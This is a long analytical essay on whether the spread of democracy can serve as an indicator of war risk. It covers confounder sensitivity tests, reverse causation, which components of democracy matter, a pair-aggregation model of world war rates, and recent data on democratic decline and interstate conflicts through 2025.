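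Jerome Cornfield and colleagues invented the method in 1959 for the debate about smoking. Some sceptics, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, suggested that a gene might cause both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Cornfield showed that if smoking itself was harmless, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of such a gene.

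Applied to war, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Count how often democratic pairs and other pairs go to war. In data for 1950 to 1992, other pairs did so about 47 times as often.
2. Suppose that democracy does nothing, and that a hidden cause of war, such as a bitter territorial claim, produces the entire difference.
3. Make that cause as powerful as possible by assuming that no pair without it ever goes to war. Each group's war rate is then proportional to how common the cause is in that group.
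4. To produce a ratio of 47, the cause must therefore be 47 times as common among the other pairs. If 20 percent of them have it, only about 0.4 percent of democratic pairs can.
5. If some pairs without the cause also go to war, the cause has to be even more unevenly spread.

The cause must also make war at least 47 times as likely. Both minimums apply only in extreme cases, and Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele later worked out what the two ratios must be together. If the cause is *a* times as common among the other pairs and makes war *b* times as likely, it can explain the link only if

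ab / (a + b − 1) ≥ 47

A cause with two equal ratios would need both to be about 93.

None of the confounders that critics have proposed is nearly this strong. To test McDonald's argument about great powers, for example, Imai and Lo looked at pairs of states in which neither had a defensive alliance with a great power. War was only about 1.4 times as likely in these pairs, and the share of pairs without such an alliance differed between democratic and other pairs by a factor of two to four, depending on the measure of democracy.

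Imai and Lo call the link between democracy and peace at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer, because 47 is about five times nine. This compares the size of the two ratios, not how certain we can be of them. Doctors have seen an enormous number of lung cancers, but there have been very few interstate wars. Under three of Imai and Lo's four measures of democracy, there were no wars between democracies, so the ratio was infinite. The figure of 47 comes from the fourth measure, under which democracies fought each other only in the 1970s. If that was a single war, one more would have cut the ratio to about 24.

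The ratios for smaller conflicts are far less dramatic. Depending on the measure of democracy, other pairs had militarized disputes 2.1 to 2.6 times as often as democratic pairs, and disputes with deaths 2.7 to 7.4 times as often. All of these are below the figure for smoking. A moderately strong hidden cause could therefore explain why democracies have fewer disputes, where the data are plentiful. The link looks almost unbreakable only for wars, where they are scarce. (The war ratio is still the one that matters most for an indicator of large-scale war.)

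Imai and Lo describe a confounder that is 47 times more prevalent in democratic pairs. Strictly, explaining the whole link requires a cause of war that is 47 times as common in the other pairs. This distinction matters if the confounder is a cause of peace. Suppose some condition completely prevents war, and 99 percent of democratic pairs and 53 percent of other pairs have it. The condition is less than twice as common among democratic pairs, but its absence is 47 times as common among other pairs (47 percent against 1 percent), which is enough to explain the whole link.

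Such a condition would still have to be almost universal among democracies and almost perfect at preventing war. Great-power protection isn't that effective, since protected states have fought wars. Settled borders might come closer, at least among neighbours. The analysis makes it unlikely that a single hidden cause explains the absence of war between democracies, but the comparison with smoking is slightly too strong.

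### Mistakes and reverse causation

A test for hidden causes assumes that the historical data are accurate. If researchers miscoded who fought whom or which states were democracies, the ratio of 47 is wrong. Even a few errors could change it greatly, because so few wars are involved. Imai and Lo's data also end in 1992, so they leave out the Kargil war of 1999.

Scoring errors can also be biased. Experts who score a country's past institutions usually know which wars it fought. If they think worse of a government because it attacked a democracy, they may give it a lower democracy score, and the conflict then no longer counts as a war between democracies. This extends Oren's point about Imperial Germany to the people who make the datasets.

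Peace might also cause democracy. Mousseau and Shi (1999), in *A Test for Reverse Causality in the Democratic Peace Relationship*, distinguish regime changes that happen before a war, as a government prepares for it, from those that happen during or after it. The first kind is the biggest problem for the theory. If a government cancels elections because it plans to attack a neighbouring democracy, the data will record a war between an autocracy and a democracy, although both countries were democracies when the dispute began.

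Regime changes during a war are less of a problem if researchers classify each country by the regime it had when the war started. For example, Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, but that can't explain whom it was fighting in 1939. Changes after a war may matter over a longer period, because if war tends to destroy democracies, the surviving ones will be concentrated in peaceful places.

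Researchers can address reverse causation, in which the risk of war affects democracy, by using each state's democracy score from earlier years and accounting for the pair's past conflicts. John Oneal, Bruce Russett and Michael Berbaum did so for 1885 to 1992 in *Causes of Peace* (2003) and found that democracy still reduced disputes. They also found that trade reduced disputes and that disputes reduced later trade. Earlier scores only partly solve the problem because a government can start to change its institutions years before a war it expects.

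Another approach is to find something that affects democracy but has no other influence on conflict. Researchers who tried this with national fertility rates concluded that joint democracy does not bring peace and that democracies may even be more likely to attack each other. Their result depends on the assumption that fertility affects conflict only through democracy, which is hard to believe because high-fertility countries are also poorer and have more young men of fighting age.

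According to the Democracy Action Lab, most studies find that the link is robust, including recent ones that use newer data and more advanced methods. That seems a fair description of the link, but it is less certain whether democracy causes the peace, and this may depend on which part of democracy is meant.

### Which parts of democracy matter

V-Dem's detailed scores allow researchers to study democracy as a matter of degree and to examine its components separately. In *An interactive model of democratic peace* (2021), Altman and colleagues revised their earlier test of a pair of countries' average democracy score and the gap between the two countries' scores. The paper covers militarized disputes that caused deaths, and a higher average was again associated with a lower risk.

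The new finding is about unequal pairs, which can be peaceful after all if their average is high enough.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a pair's average democracy score limits the gap between its two scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, two states with an average of *m* can differ by at most twice the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*. If the average is 0.5, one state could be a perfect democracy and the other a total autocracy. If it is 0.8, the lower score can't be below 0.6, so at worst the pair is an excellent democracy and a mediocre one. On a plot of gap against average, every possible pair falls inside a triangle that peaks at an average of 0.5 and narrows towards both ends.

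An indicator would track democratic backsliding more accurately with continuous scores than with a cutoff. Suppose two neighbours both score 0.9, and one falls to 0.7. Their average falls only to 0.8, so the finding suggests they should remain fairly safe from a deadly dispute, though the risk has probably gone up a little. An indicator with a cutoff at 0.75 would exaggerate the change by recording the loss of a democratic pair, while one with a cutoff at 0.65 would record no change.

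Håvard Hegre, Michael Bernhard and Jan Teorell also used V-Dem's data, but to find out which constraints on leaders do the work. They separated three:

- elections, through which voters can remove a leader
- other branches of government, mainly legislatures and courts, which can block or investigate the executive
- civil society, meaning the associations, unions, churches and campaign groups that can organise protest between elections

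One study found that elections mattered less for peace than checks by other institutions and a strong civil society. This counts against explanations based on a leader's fear of losing the next election. But the other two may depend on elections to work, and nearly every country with a strong, free civil society also holds competitive elections, so their effects are hard to separate.

Peace is probably linked more firmly to civil society than to checks on the executive by other branches of government. In *A Differentiated View on the Interplay Between Democratic and Territorial Peace Theory*, Honegger combined measures of democracy and settled borders. He argues that the civic side of democracy is associated with peace even after accounting for borders, but that some other factor distorts the apparent link between peace and checks on the executive. This fits Gibler's view that territorial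 threats strengthen the executive, because a country with a dangerous border would then have both weak checks and more disputes.

These results are a reason to include civil society in the indicator, along with elections and the rule of law. V-Dem scores each separately every year, so a forecaster could see civil society decline well before a country formally stops being a democracy.

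## Does a world with more democracies have fewer wars?

Even if democracies never fight each other, a new democracy can make war more likely. Suppose one country in a region of ten autocracies becomes a democracy. The region still has no pair of democracies, but it now has nine mixed pairs, each made up of a democracy and an autocracy. If mixed pairs fight more often than pairs of autocracies, war in the region has become more likely. When a second country becomes a democracy, the region gains its first democratic pair, but the number of mixed pairs also rises, from nine to sixteen. It keeps rising until half of the countries are democracies.

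### Adding up the pairs

Gleditsch and Håvard Hegre set out a formal model of this effect in 1997. A simple version uses only the share of states that are democracies, *d*, and the war rate for each kind of pair: w(DD) for two democracies, w(DA) for a mixed pair and w(AA) for two autocracies.

In a world of many states, about d² of all pairs consist of two democracies, (1 − d)² consist of two autocracies, and the remaining 2d(1 − d) are mixed. Multiplying each share by the matching war rate gives the expected war rate of the whole world:

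W(d) = d²·w(DD) + 2d(1 − d)·w(DA) + (1 − d)²·w(AA)

Now suppose that democracies never fight each other, that pairs of autocracies have a war rate of 1, and that mixed pairs are 1.5 times as warlike. Then:

W(d) = 3d(1 − d) + (1 − d)² = 1 + d − 2d²

A world without democracies has a war rate of 1. The rate rises to 1.125 when a quarter of states are democracies and returns to 1 when half are. It then falls, reaching zero when every state is a democracy.

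The same change in the share of democracies can therefore raise or lower W, depending on the starting share. An increase from 10 to 20 percent raises W from 1.08 to 1.12, while an increase from 60 to 70 percent lowers it from 0.88 to 0.72.

If mixed pairs fight *m* times as often as pairs of autocracies, and *m* is greater than 1, the war rate rises until the share of democracies reaches d = (m − 1)/(2m − 1), then falls back to its starting level at twice that share.

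| War rate of mixed pairs (autocratic pairs = 1) | Share of democracies at the peak | War rate at the peak | Share at which the rate is back to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No peak; the rate falls from the start | – | – |
| 1.5 | 25% | 1.13 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 67% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.80 | 80% |

The war rate always peaks before half of all states are democracies. Past the halfway point, each additional democracy reduces the war rate, no matter how dangerous pairs of a democracy and a non-democracy are.

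One can also find the peak without knowing *m*, by comparing how often democracies and autocracies fight. A state that changes from an autocracy to a democracy goes from the typical autocracy's war rate to the typical democracy's, so the curve peaks where the two rates are equal. With the numbers above and a quarter of states democratic, a democracy's average war rate across its possible opponents is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, and an autocracy's is 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.125. When half of all states are democracies, the rate is 0.75 for a democracy and 1.25 for an autocracy, because democracies have fewer potential enemies and autocracies have more.

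The monadic claim, that democracies are more peaceful in general, therefore matters for the indicator. It can be false when there are few democracies and become true as democracy spreads, even if democracies and other states keep behaving the same way towards each kind of country. Gleditsch reports that democracies fought somewhat less often than other states during and after the Cold War, though not over the past two centuries as a whole. Under the formula, this suggests that the world has passed the peak.

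These counts may understate the true difference, because democracies often join coalitions in which they do little of the fighting. The Netherlands, for example, counts as a participant in the Korean War, although Gleditsch puts its casualties at only about 100.

### Where the formula is unrealistic

The formula's least realistic assumption is that pairs form at random, so that a democracy's chance of facing an autocracy in a dispute matches the share of autocracies in the world. Most countries can fight only their neighbours, and neighbours tend to have similar regimes. Gartzke and Weisiger describe Europe as almost entirely democratic, and Africa and the Middle East as mostly autocratic.

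Clustering of this kind can remove the early rise in war. Suppose it halves the number of mixed pairs, and that half of the lost pairs become democratic and half autocratic. With the same war rates as before, the formula becomes W = 1 − d², which falls as d rises from 0. At d = 0.5 the war rate is 0.75, compared with 1 without clustering.

It also makes more sense to apply the curve to each region than to the whole world. Gleditsch thinks Europe may be far enough along the curve for more democracy to reduce war there, while a new democracy in the Middle East might look like a challenge to its autocratic neighbours and provoke a war. Adding one democracy to the world's total could therefore raise or lower the risk of war, depending on where it is.

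The formula also assumes that the three war rates stay the same as democracy spreads. Gleditsch expects autocracies to become more cautious in a mostly democratic world, because they could hardly attack a democratic neighbour without facing retaliation from others. This would make the war rate fall faster than the formula predicts. Gartzke and Weisiger argue that democracies have less reason to stick together once they dominate the world, which would make it fall more slowly. If Gartzke and Weisiger are right, W would never reach zero.

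The figure of 1.5 for mixed pairs is only an illustration. In their review of the research, Gartzke and Weisiger cite several studies that found fewer conflicts between autocracies than in mixed pairs. D. Scott Bennett's 2006 study, which they consider the most sophisticated, found this only among autocracies with consistently autocratic institutions, and the effect was smaller than among democracies. Karen Petersen classified autocracies differently in 2004 and found no such effect.

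Mixed pairs may not be the most likely to start very large wars. The six deadliest interstate wars on Gleditsch's list all began between two non-democracies. If pairs of autocracies are at least as likely as mixed pairs to start a war on that scale, the risk of such wars falls with each new democracy, starting with the first. The hump would then be a problem for an indicator of ordinary wars but not for one of large-scale war. Six wars are too few to establish this, and a formula for pairs can't show how a war between two states draws in others.

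### Two centuries of democracy and war

Gleditsch and Hegre also checked whether the historical record fits the curve by comparing the spread of democracy with the share of countries fighting interstate wars each year. More democracy went together with more war before the Second World War and with less war after it. Gleditsch later extended the comparison to 2002 and called the support for the curve tentative.

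The evidence may not support even a tentative conclusion. The two world wars fell in the middle of the period, so almost any explanation that predicts the worst wars in those years would fit. The predicted change is also far too small. If mixed pairs are 1.5 times as warlike, the formula predicts a rise in war of at most 12.5 percent, but the share of countries at war increased many times over in 1914 and 1939. An effect as small as the predicted one would be undetectable in such data.

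An earlier study, *Regime Types and International Conflict, 1816-1976* (Maoz and Abdolali, 1989), found that when democratic pairs made up a larger share of all pairs of states, there were more militarized disputes but fewer wars, and a smaller proportion of disputes became wars. The result for wars matters more for an indicator of large-scale war.

The increase in disputes may have little to do with democracy. The number of states grew from about two dozen in 1816 to roughly 150 in 1976, and more states have more opportunities for disputes. According to McLaughlin, the pattern of more disputes and fewer wars is from the twentieth century. In the nineteenth century, larger shares of democratic pairs and of autocratic pairs were each associated with less conflict on most measures.

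McLaughlin thought it was a mistake to infer what happens in the whole world by adding up findings about pairs of states and individual states. The finding that democracies fight as often as other states was disputed, and states also respond to the world around them. A government surrounded by states that settle quarrels through arbitration may start to do so too, even if it is an autocracy, and a table of pairs with fixed war rates cannot account for this.

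She therefore studied the world as a single unit, relating the share of democracies to the share of states at war from 1816 to 1988. By her count, the world had one democracy in 1816, or 4 percent of states, and 76 in 1992, or 42 percent. She estimated two equations together, one for the effect of democracy on war and one for the effect of war on democracy, accounting for trade and the concentration of military power among the major powers. She found that more democracy led to less war, but also that more war led to more democracy.

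This probably explains why McLaughlin's result differs from Gleditsch and Hegre's for the years before 1945. The defeat of autocratic empires in 1918 created new democracies in central and eastern Europe. If war produces democracies, the two can rise together even while democracy reduces war, and a simple comparison of trends will miss the reduction. Her method can separate the two effects, but only if her equations are right about the timing and everything else that matters, including world trade, which she measured by British exports.

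McLaughlin also repeated the analysis on overlapping periods of 30, 40 and 50 years and found that the effect of democracy changed over time. Democracy made no statistically significant difference until the First World War, and its effect was strongest after the Second World War. The largest wars caused the sharpest breaks in her estimates, so these results may depend heavily on the two world wars.

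Her later article with Gates and Hegre used a Kalman filter, which updates the estimated relationship each year as new data come in. The article again showed that democratisation tends to follow war and that it reduces war, increasingly so over time. They took this growing effect as support for their argument that the rules democracies follow among themselves were spreading to other states.

However, the formula predicts the same growing effect even if rules don't spread. With the war rates used above, an increase in democracies from 20 to 30 percent leaves W unchanged at 1.12, while an increase from 40 to 50 percent lowers it from 1.08 to 1. Each new democracy does more for peace than the previous one because it has more democracies to be at peace with. The growing effect supports using the spread of democracy as an indicator under either explanation, but it isn't evidence that autocracies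 have become more peaceful.

To find out whether states behave differently, we have to check whether the war rates of the pairs themselves have changed. Cederman's *Back to Kant* (2002) does this with standard conflict data. It argues that Kant expected states to learn peace gradually, with wars as setbacks and lessons, and that peace among democracies has grown stronger over time. This fits Layne's near-wars between democracies, three of which took place in the nineteenth century. Cederman's *Modeling the Democratic Peace as a Kantian Selection Process* (2001) uses a computer simulation to examine how such a peace could emerge if democracies can pick out like-minded states and cooperate with them.

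But Gartzke and Weisiger point out that anything else that grew along with democracy could produce the same trend. Poor measurement could also produce it. The Polity index gives the United States a perfect score in the late 1840s, when slavery was legal and women could not vote. If many early states labeled democracies were not very democratic, peace among democracies will seem to strengthen as the label becomes more accurate.

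Ray objects more generally that studies of the whole world can't show which countries stopped fighting each other. Suppose democracy spreads and wars also become rarer, but the decline in war happens because two autocratic rivals have acquired nuclear weapons and no longer dare to fight each other. The share of countries that are democracies would rise and the share at war would fall, as democratic peace theory predicts, even though relations between democracies did not contribute to the decline.

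### Democracy or similarity?

In the formula, the mix of regimes could matter for two reasons. Democracies may be peaceful towards each other, and states with different regimes may be hostile to each other. Gartzke and Weisiger (2014), in *Under Construction*, tried to separate these effects. They found that differences between regimes made war more likely and economic development made it less likely, while the overall level of democracy in the world had no consistent effect.

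Their explanation for the effect of development is that rich and powerful countries benefit from order, so they discourage others from fighting while still using force for their own purposes. If this is right, average income would be a better indicator than the share of democracies, and it would also be useful to measure how mixed the world's regimes are.

However, the historical record makes it hard for any statistical model to separate the effect of democracy from the effect of similarity. If states are paired at random, the share of mixed pairs is the same when 25 percent of states are democracies as when 75 percent are. Comparing these two worlds would show the effect of democracy with the amount of difference held constant. With the war rates used above, the mostly democratic world would have a little over half as much war (0.625 against 1.125). But by McLaughlin's count, democracies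 never made up more than about 42 percent of states through 1992, and over most of the record, more democracy also meant more mixed pairs.

Crescenzi and Kadera (2016), in *Built to last*, reanalysed the data and found errors and unstable results in Gartzke and Weisiger's tests. In their corrected analysis, militarized conflict began less often when the world's democracies were materially strong as a group. They also argued that the models with a measure of regime difference, when properly interpreted, show that democracy within a pair of states reduces conflict. They think researchers should treat the effects of development and democracy as complementary.

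The correction weakens the claim that democracy does not reduce war in the world as a whole. But it supports measuring democracies' combined strength rather than their number, in line with the model that Kadera and Crescenzi built earlier with Shannon.

These studies agree more about the recent past than about the whole period. Gleditsch and Hegre, Cederman, and McLaughlin and her later co-authors all find a more favourable relationship between democracy and peace in later years, and the formula gives a reason to expect one. That makes the indicator more useful now than it would have been in 1900. But most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from the decades after 1945, when American power, nuclear weapons and rising incomes could also have made war less likely.

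### Countries between autocracy and democracy

The formula sorts states into democracies and autocracies, which leaves out countries changing from one to the other. According to the Democracy Action Lab, Maoz and Abdolali concluded that stable, clearly defined regimes reduced the risk of severe conflict. If so, a country might be most dangerous while it is becoming a democracy.

Mansfield and Snyder developed this idea most fully. In their 2002 study, the risk of war rose when an autocracy became only partly democratic, especially if its government institutions were weak. Transitions that led quickly to full democracy were much less dangerous. The states in transition tended to start these wars themselves rather than be attacked while they were weak.

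Their explanation is about what politicians do when they need mass support but don't yet have to answer fully to voters:

1. Political opening brings many new groups into politics, while parties, courts and the press are still too weak to manage the competition between them.
2. Generals, landowners and others who did well under the old regime need popular support to keep their position. Nationalism lets them claim to speak for the people and call their opponents traitors.
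3. These groups trade favours. In Germany before 1914, landowners supported the naval programme that industrialists wanted, and industrialists supported high tariffs on food in return.
4. Rivals try to sound even more patriotic. The German Navy League argued that if enemies really surrounded the country, the government was too weak to deal with them. The government responded by provoking crises with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911.
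5. Other states can't tell who is in charge. In July 1914, Austria's chief of staff wondered whether Germany's chancellor or its top general was making the decisions.

Each step reverses something that is supposed to keep democracies at peace. Voters get a distorted picture of the risks, no opposition party has a reason to urge caution, and the government's threats and promises are hard to believe. The dyadic claim survives if Imperial Germany is not counted as a democracy, but on this account its partial democracy helped to cause the First World War. If so, the spread of partly democratic institutions can raise the risk that the indicator is meant to track.

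The statistical evidence is weaker than the story. Critics of Mansfield and Snyder's earlier work, including Maoz, worried that they had measured regime change over periods so long that events at the beginning could hardly have influenced foreign policy at the end. The 2002 study used a more refined design and found that moves towards democracy were significantly more dangerous than moves towards autocracy, contradicting Michael Ward and Kristian Gleditsch's 1998 conclusion.

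Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson raised a more serious problem in 2009. They found that hardly any countries with weak institutions had fought a war during an incomplete transition to democracy, and that Mansfield and Snyder's statistical result depended entirely on the wars that broke up the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. Mansfield and Snyder defended their argument, but a pattern that depends on one empire's collapse is not a good basis for adjusting an indicator.

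Even if the effect is real, it would not change a worldwide average much. If 2 percent of countries were in a dangerous transition in a given year, and each was twice as likely as other countries to start a war, there would be only 2 percent more wars. The danger would matter far more if one of the countries in transition were a major power, as Germany was.

Keeping a separate list of powerful countries whose regimes are changing therefore seems better than subtracting from the indicator for every transition. A simple count of democracies has the opposite fault, because it rises as soon as a country crosses the cutoff. The country may take years to develop the courts, parties and independent press that are supposed to make it peaceful. Requiring a country to stay above the cutoff for, say, ten years would reduce this problem but make the indicator slower to change.

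### War can change regimes

McLaughlin finds that war increases democracy, even though governments at war often censor the press and lock up opponents. Her explanation, which Gleditsch shares, is that democracies win most of the wars they fight, and a regime that loses a war often falls. The victors can then help set up a democracy in its place, as they did in Germany and Japan after 1945.

The most detailed recent study, Benmelech and Monteiro's *War and Democratic Backsliding* (2026), finds the opposite effect, but mostly for a different kind of war. It follows countries that entered one of 135 armed conflicts since 1948, each involving at least one government and causing at least 25 battle deaths in a year. It compares each country with others in the same region that stayed out of conflict from five years before the country's conflict began until ten years after. It measures democracy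 as the average of V-Dem's five main indexes.

When a conflict began, democracy fell by about 3 percent relative to the comparison countries, and it kept falling for eight years, although the median conflict lasted only three. After ten years it was 13 percent lower. Governments censored the media, purged judges and restricted the freedom to form associations. In the first year of a conflict, countries were 16 percentage points more likely to suspend their constitution.

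The decline was limited to certain kinds of conflict:

| Conflicts followed by a decline | Conflicts with no clear decline |
|---|---|
| A country's first conflict (about 30 percent after ten years) | Later conflicts |
| Conflicts within a country (about 16 percent) | Conflicts between states |
| Conflicts the government won (nearly 40 percent) | Conflicts the government lost |

Among conflicts within countries, democracy declined mainly in ethnically divided societies. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that leaders take more power during war because they have the opportunity, rather than because fighting requires it. Governments that became more autocratic were no more likely to win, and democracy kept declining long after most of the fighting had ended.

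Countries that entered a conflict had been becoming more democratic beforehand, slightly faster than the comparison countries. Benmelech and Monteiro treat this as a reason to trust their finding of a later decline, since democracy was not already falling. The decline was also unchanged when they dropped the countries with the steepest trends before the conflict. But the earlier rise is also what one would expect if political openings sometimes lead to violence, as Mansfield and Snyder claim. Since most of these conflicts were civil wars, the rise is only indirect support for a claim about wars between states.

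The result for interstate conflicts is less certain than the others. Only about thirty of the 135 conflicts (22 percent) were not civil conflicts, and a moderate decline could be hard to detect in so few. The study also leaves out countries that had another conflict in the same period, so it provides little evidence about states that fight often; the United States, for example, appears only twice.

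Benmelech and Monteiro's findings may differ from McLaughlin's because the two studies cover different kinds of war. McLaughlin's data cover interstate wars, including the world wars, in which defeat destroyed several autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro's data cover the years since 1948 and consist mainly of governments fighting rebels. A government that defeats rebels stays in power with a stronger army and a weaker opposition, while one that loses a major interstate war may fall.

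Both effects create false signals in the indicator. A wave of civil wars could lower the world's democracy scores for a decade, and someone watching the indicator might mistake this for a warning of war between major powers. They could check how much of the decline comes from countries with recent internal conflicts. If most of it does, the decline is mainly a result of past wars, although those countries may still become more dangerous to their neighbours.

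The indicator would be falsely reassuring after a world war that brings down autocratic empires. In 1920 it would have pointed to a lower risk of war because Europe was more democratic than ever before, but many of the new democracies had collapsed by 1939.

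## What have democratic decline and rising conflict since 2010 shown?

Since about 2010, democracy has declined in many countries and armed conflict has become much more common, which is roughly what one would expect if the spread of democracy indicates the risk of war. But the decline looks large or small depending on whether one counts countries or people, and most current conflicts are civil wars, which democratic peace theory does not cover.

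### How much democracy has declined

In 2025, democracy declined in more countries than it improved in for the 11th year in a row, according to *The Global State of Democracy 2026* by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. However, 81 percent of the report's indicators across all countries did not change.

Counts of democracies differ more from one index to another:

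| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, all democracies | 87 of 179 countries | 95 in 2016 |
| V-Dem, liberal democracies only | 31 | 45 in 2009 |
| Freedom House, Free countries | 88 of 195 | 87 in 2005 |
| Freedom House, Not Free countries | 59 | 45 in 2005 |
| Bertelsmann Transformation Index, democracies | 44 percent | 55 percent in 2006 |

The V-Dem figures come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The report places 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number of democracies could be between 74 and 95. That range is wider than the fall in the number of democracies since 2016, although errors that persist from year to year would affect both the 2016 count and the latest one.

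Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* reports that the number of Free countries has hardly changed in twenty years, while 19 Partly Free countries have become Not Free. An indicator based on the share of Free countries would therefore have given no warning.

The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, whose figures appear in BTI Blog's *The Erosion of Democracy*, shows the steepest fall and the lowest share of democracies. This is partly because it leaves out the long-established Western democracies, which have mostly remained democratic. It has also added countries since 2006, so its two percentages cover slightly different groups.

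Researchers disagree about whether the decline is continuing. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from the research arm of The Economist Group, describes 2025 as a stabilisation after eight years of falling scores. Nearly three quarters of countries improved or stayed the same. Argentina was among the five biggest improvers, but V-Dem counts it among the countries that are becoming more autocratic. Nord and colleagues note that the number of countries becoming more autocratic has fallen from a record 50 in 2021 to 44, but they warn that the figure is often revised upward as new data come in.

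### A few large countries

The decline looks much worse when large countries count for more. V-Dem's average score for liberal democracy has fallen by 10 percent from its peak if every country counts equally. Weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 percent, and weighted by economic output, by 36 percent.

India accounts for much of the difference. By V-Dem's count, the share of the world's people living in democracies fell from half in 2005 to 26 percent in 2025. India has nearly 18 percent of the world's population, and V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy. Among people outside India, the share fell only from about 39 to 32 percent. Freedom House's press release (2026) reports that 21 percent of people live in Free countries, down from 46 percent two decades ago. India's downgrade to Partly Free accounts for about 18 of those 25 points.

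The indexes' ratings differ more for India than for the United States or Israel. The EIU scores below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are from *Democracy Index 2024* (2025).

| Country | V-Dem, 2025 | Freedom House, 2025 | EIU, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy (liberal until 2024) | Free | Flawed democracy, 7.85 |
| Israel | Electoral democracy (liberal until 2022) | Free | Flawed democracy, 7.80 |
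| India | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free | Flawed democracy, 7.29 |

V-Dem calls a country an "electoral autocracy" if it holds multiparty elections but has too little freedom of expression, freedom of association or electoral fairness to count as a democracy. India's score in the EIU index fell by another 0.33 in 2025, which would still leave it a flawed democracy.

The downgrade of the United States does not change V-Dem's total number of democracies, but it may still matter for peace because the biggest fall was in the legislature's ability to constrain the president. Nord and colleagues report that this measure lost a third of its value in 2025 and reached its lowest level in over a century. Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell found that such checks matter more for peace than elections do. If they are right, a simple count of democracies does not reflect one of the year's most important changes.

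The American score could still rise or fall. V-Dem places the country close enough to the threshold for liberal democracy that it might still qualify. According to the V-Dem Institute, experts score some aspects of elections only in years with a national election, so the November 2026 midterms will first affect scores in the next edition.

### Civil wars and wars between states

Most figures on recent conflict come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts a conflict once it has killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), 65 conflicts involved at least one government in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. That number has nearly doubled since 2010. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most conflicts to reach that level since 1992.

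Only eight of the 65 were between states. The other 57 were mostly governments fighting rebels. Democratic decline may have contributed to some of these or resulted from them, since Benmelech and Monteiro found that civil wars weaken democracy. But the 57 are not evidence for or against the dyadic claim.

Interstate conflict also began to rise much later than democracy began to decline. Uppsala recorded two interstate conflicts in 2023, when V-Dem's count of liberal democracies had been falling for well over a decade. The number rose to four in 2024 and eight in 2025 (Rustad, 2026, *Conflict trends*). There were 59 conflicts involving governments in 2023 (Uppsala University, 2025, *UCDP*), and the six additional interstate conflicts account for roughly the whole increase in that total since then.

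The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts somewhat differently. Its *Global trends in armed conflict* puts the number of interstate conflicts at six in 2025, up from three the year before. By both counts the number doubled, but it was so low to begin with that a few separate decisions by governments could explain the increase.

These conflicts also differ greatly in size. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 battle deaths in 2025, about 62 percent of the world total. It matters more for an indicator of large-scale war than the other seven interstate conflicts combined.

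### Fewer pairs of democracies

Alexander Hudson's *Democratic decline and conflict* (International IDEA, September 2026) examines whether the two trends are connected. Hudson thinks they are too closely related to dismiss as a coincidence. He links them through his finding, based on the Lexical Index, that the democratic peace now covers fewer pairs of states than it once did. Both democracies and autocracies have started interstate conflicts in recent years, but no democracy has attacked another. Hudson concludes that the breakdown of democracy abroad is a long-term security risk for the remaining democracies.

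By a rough estimate from V-Dem's totals, which assumes the same 179 countries in both years, the number of pairs of democracies fell from 4,465 in 2016 to 3,741 in 2025, or from 28 to 23 percent of all pairs. The number of mixed pairs hardly changed, and the number of pairs of autocracies rose by 700. Pairs of liberal democracies fell by a much larger share, from 990 in 2009 to 465 in 2025. The zone of peace has therefore shrunk by about a sixth since 2016 if elections are enough to keep the peace, or by more than half since 2009 if it also takes courts and legislatures that can restrain a leader.

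The next step is to check which kinds of pairs actually fought. The table applies V-Dem's classification for 2025 to Uppsala's eight interstate conflicts.

| Conflict in 2025 | Kind of pair |
|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Two autocracies |
| India and Pakistan | Two autocracies |
| Afghanistan and Pakistan | Two autocracies |
| Cambodia and Thailand | Two autocracies |
| Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Two autocracies |
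| Israel and the United States against Iran | Mixed |
| Israel, the United States and Britain against Yemen | Mixed |
| Israel and Syria | Mixed |

None of the eight conflicts was between democracies, as the theory predicts. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because if conflicts occurred at random among pairs of countries, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of this result. Israel took part in three of the eight, so they are not independent events, and counting those three as one raises the chance to about 20 percent.

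Five of the eight were between autocracies, although only 26 percent of all pairs of countries are autocratic. That fits the pattern in Gleditsch's list of the deadliest wars, and it is another reason to worry when autocratic pairs replace democratic ones. But one of the five, Russia's war against Ukraine, is included because V-Dem classes Ukraine as an electoral autocracy, which is debatable. BTI Blog describes the war as one between an autocracy and a democracy. The war also makes Ukraine harder to classify, because the country has held no national election since Russia's full-scale invasion.

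A bigger problem for the indicator is that at least seven of the eight pairs already included an autocracy in 2010 (Russia, Afghanistan, Cambodia, Rwanda, Iran, Yemen or Syria). Joint democracy would therefore not have prevented a war in those pairs even before the recent decline. India and Pakistan are the only possible exception. The indicator moved in the right direction, but the loss of democratic pairs explains hardly any of the new interstate conflicts.

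Democratic decline could still have contributed indirectly. According to an essay on the BTI Blog, governments increasingly ignore the ban on the use of force as autocracies spread. Weaker checks on the American and Israeli leaders, according to the same essay, partly explain the two countries' attacks on Iran. This is possible, but V-Dem still classed the United States as a liberal democracy when it invaded Iraq in 2003. It is hard to know which wars stronger checks would have prevented.

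Unsettled borders explain several of the eight conflicts more directly. Rustad notes that a number of dormant border conflicts turned violent in 2025. The fighting between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan fits Gibler's account, in which territorial claims are the main source of danger. Tracking active territorial claims would have given a more specific warning than tracking V-Dem's democracy scores.

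### The 1990s

Hudson also points out that conflict increased in the 1990s while democracy spread. According to V-Dem, 73 countries were becoming more democratic in 1992, the highest number in the past fifty years. The early 1990s are the only other period since 1946 with nearly as much armed conflict as today. An indicator that treated every gain in democracy as a fall in the risk of conflict would have wrongly shown that risk falling.

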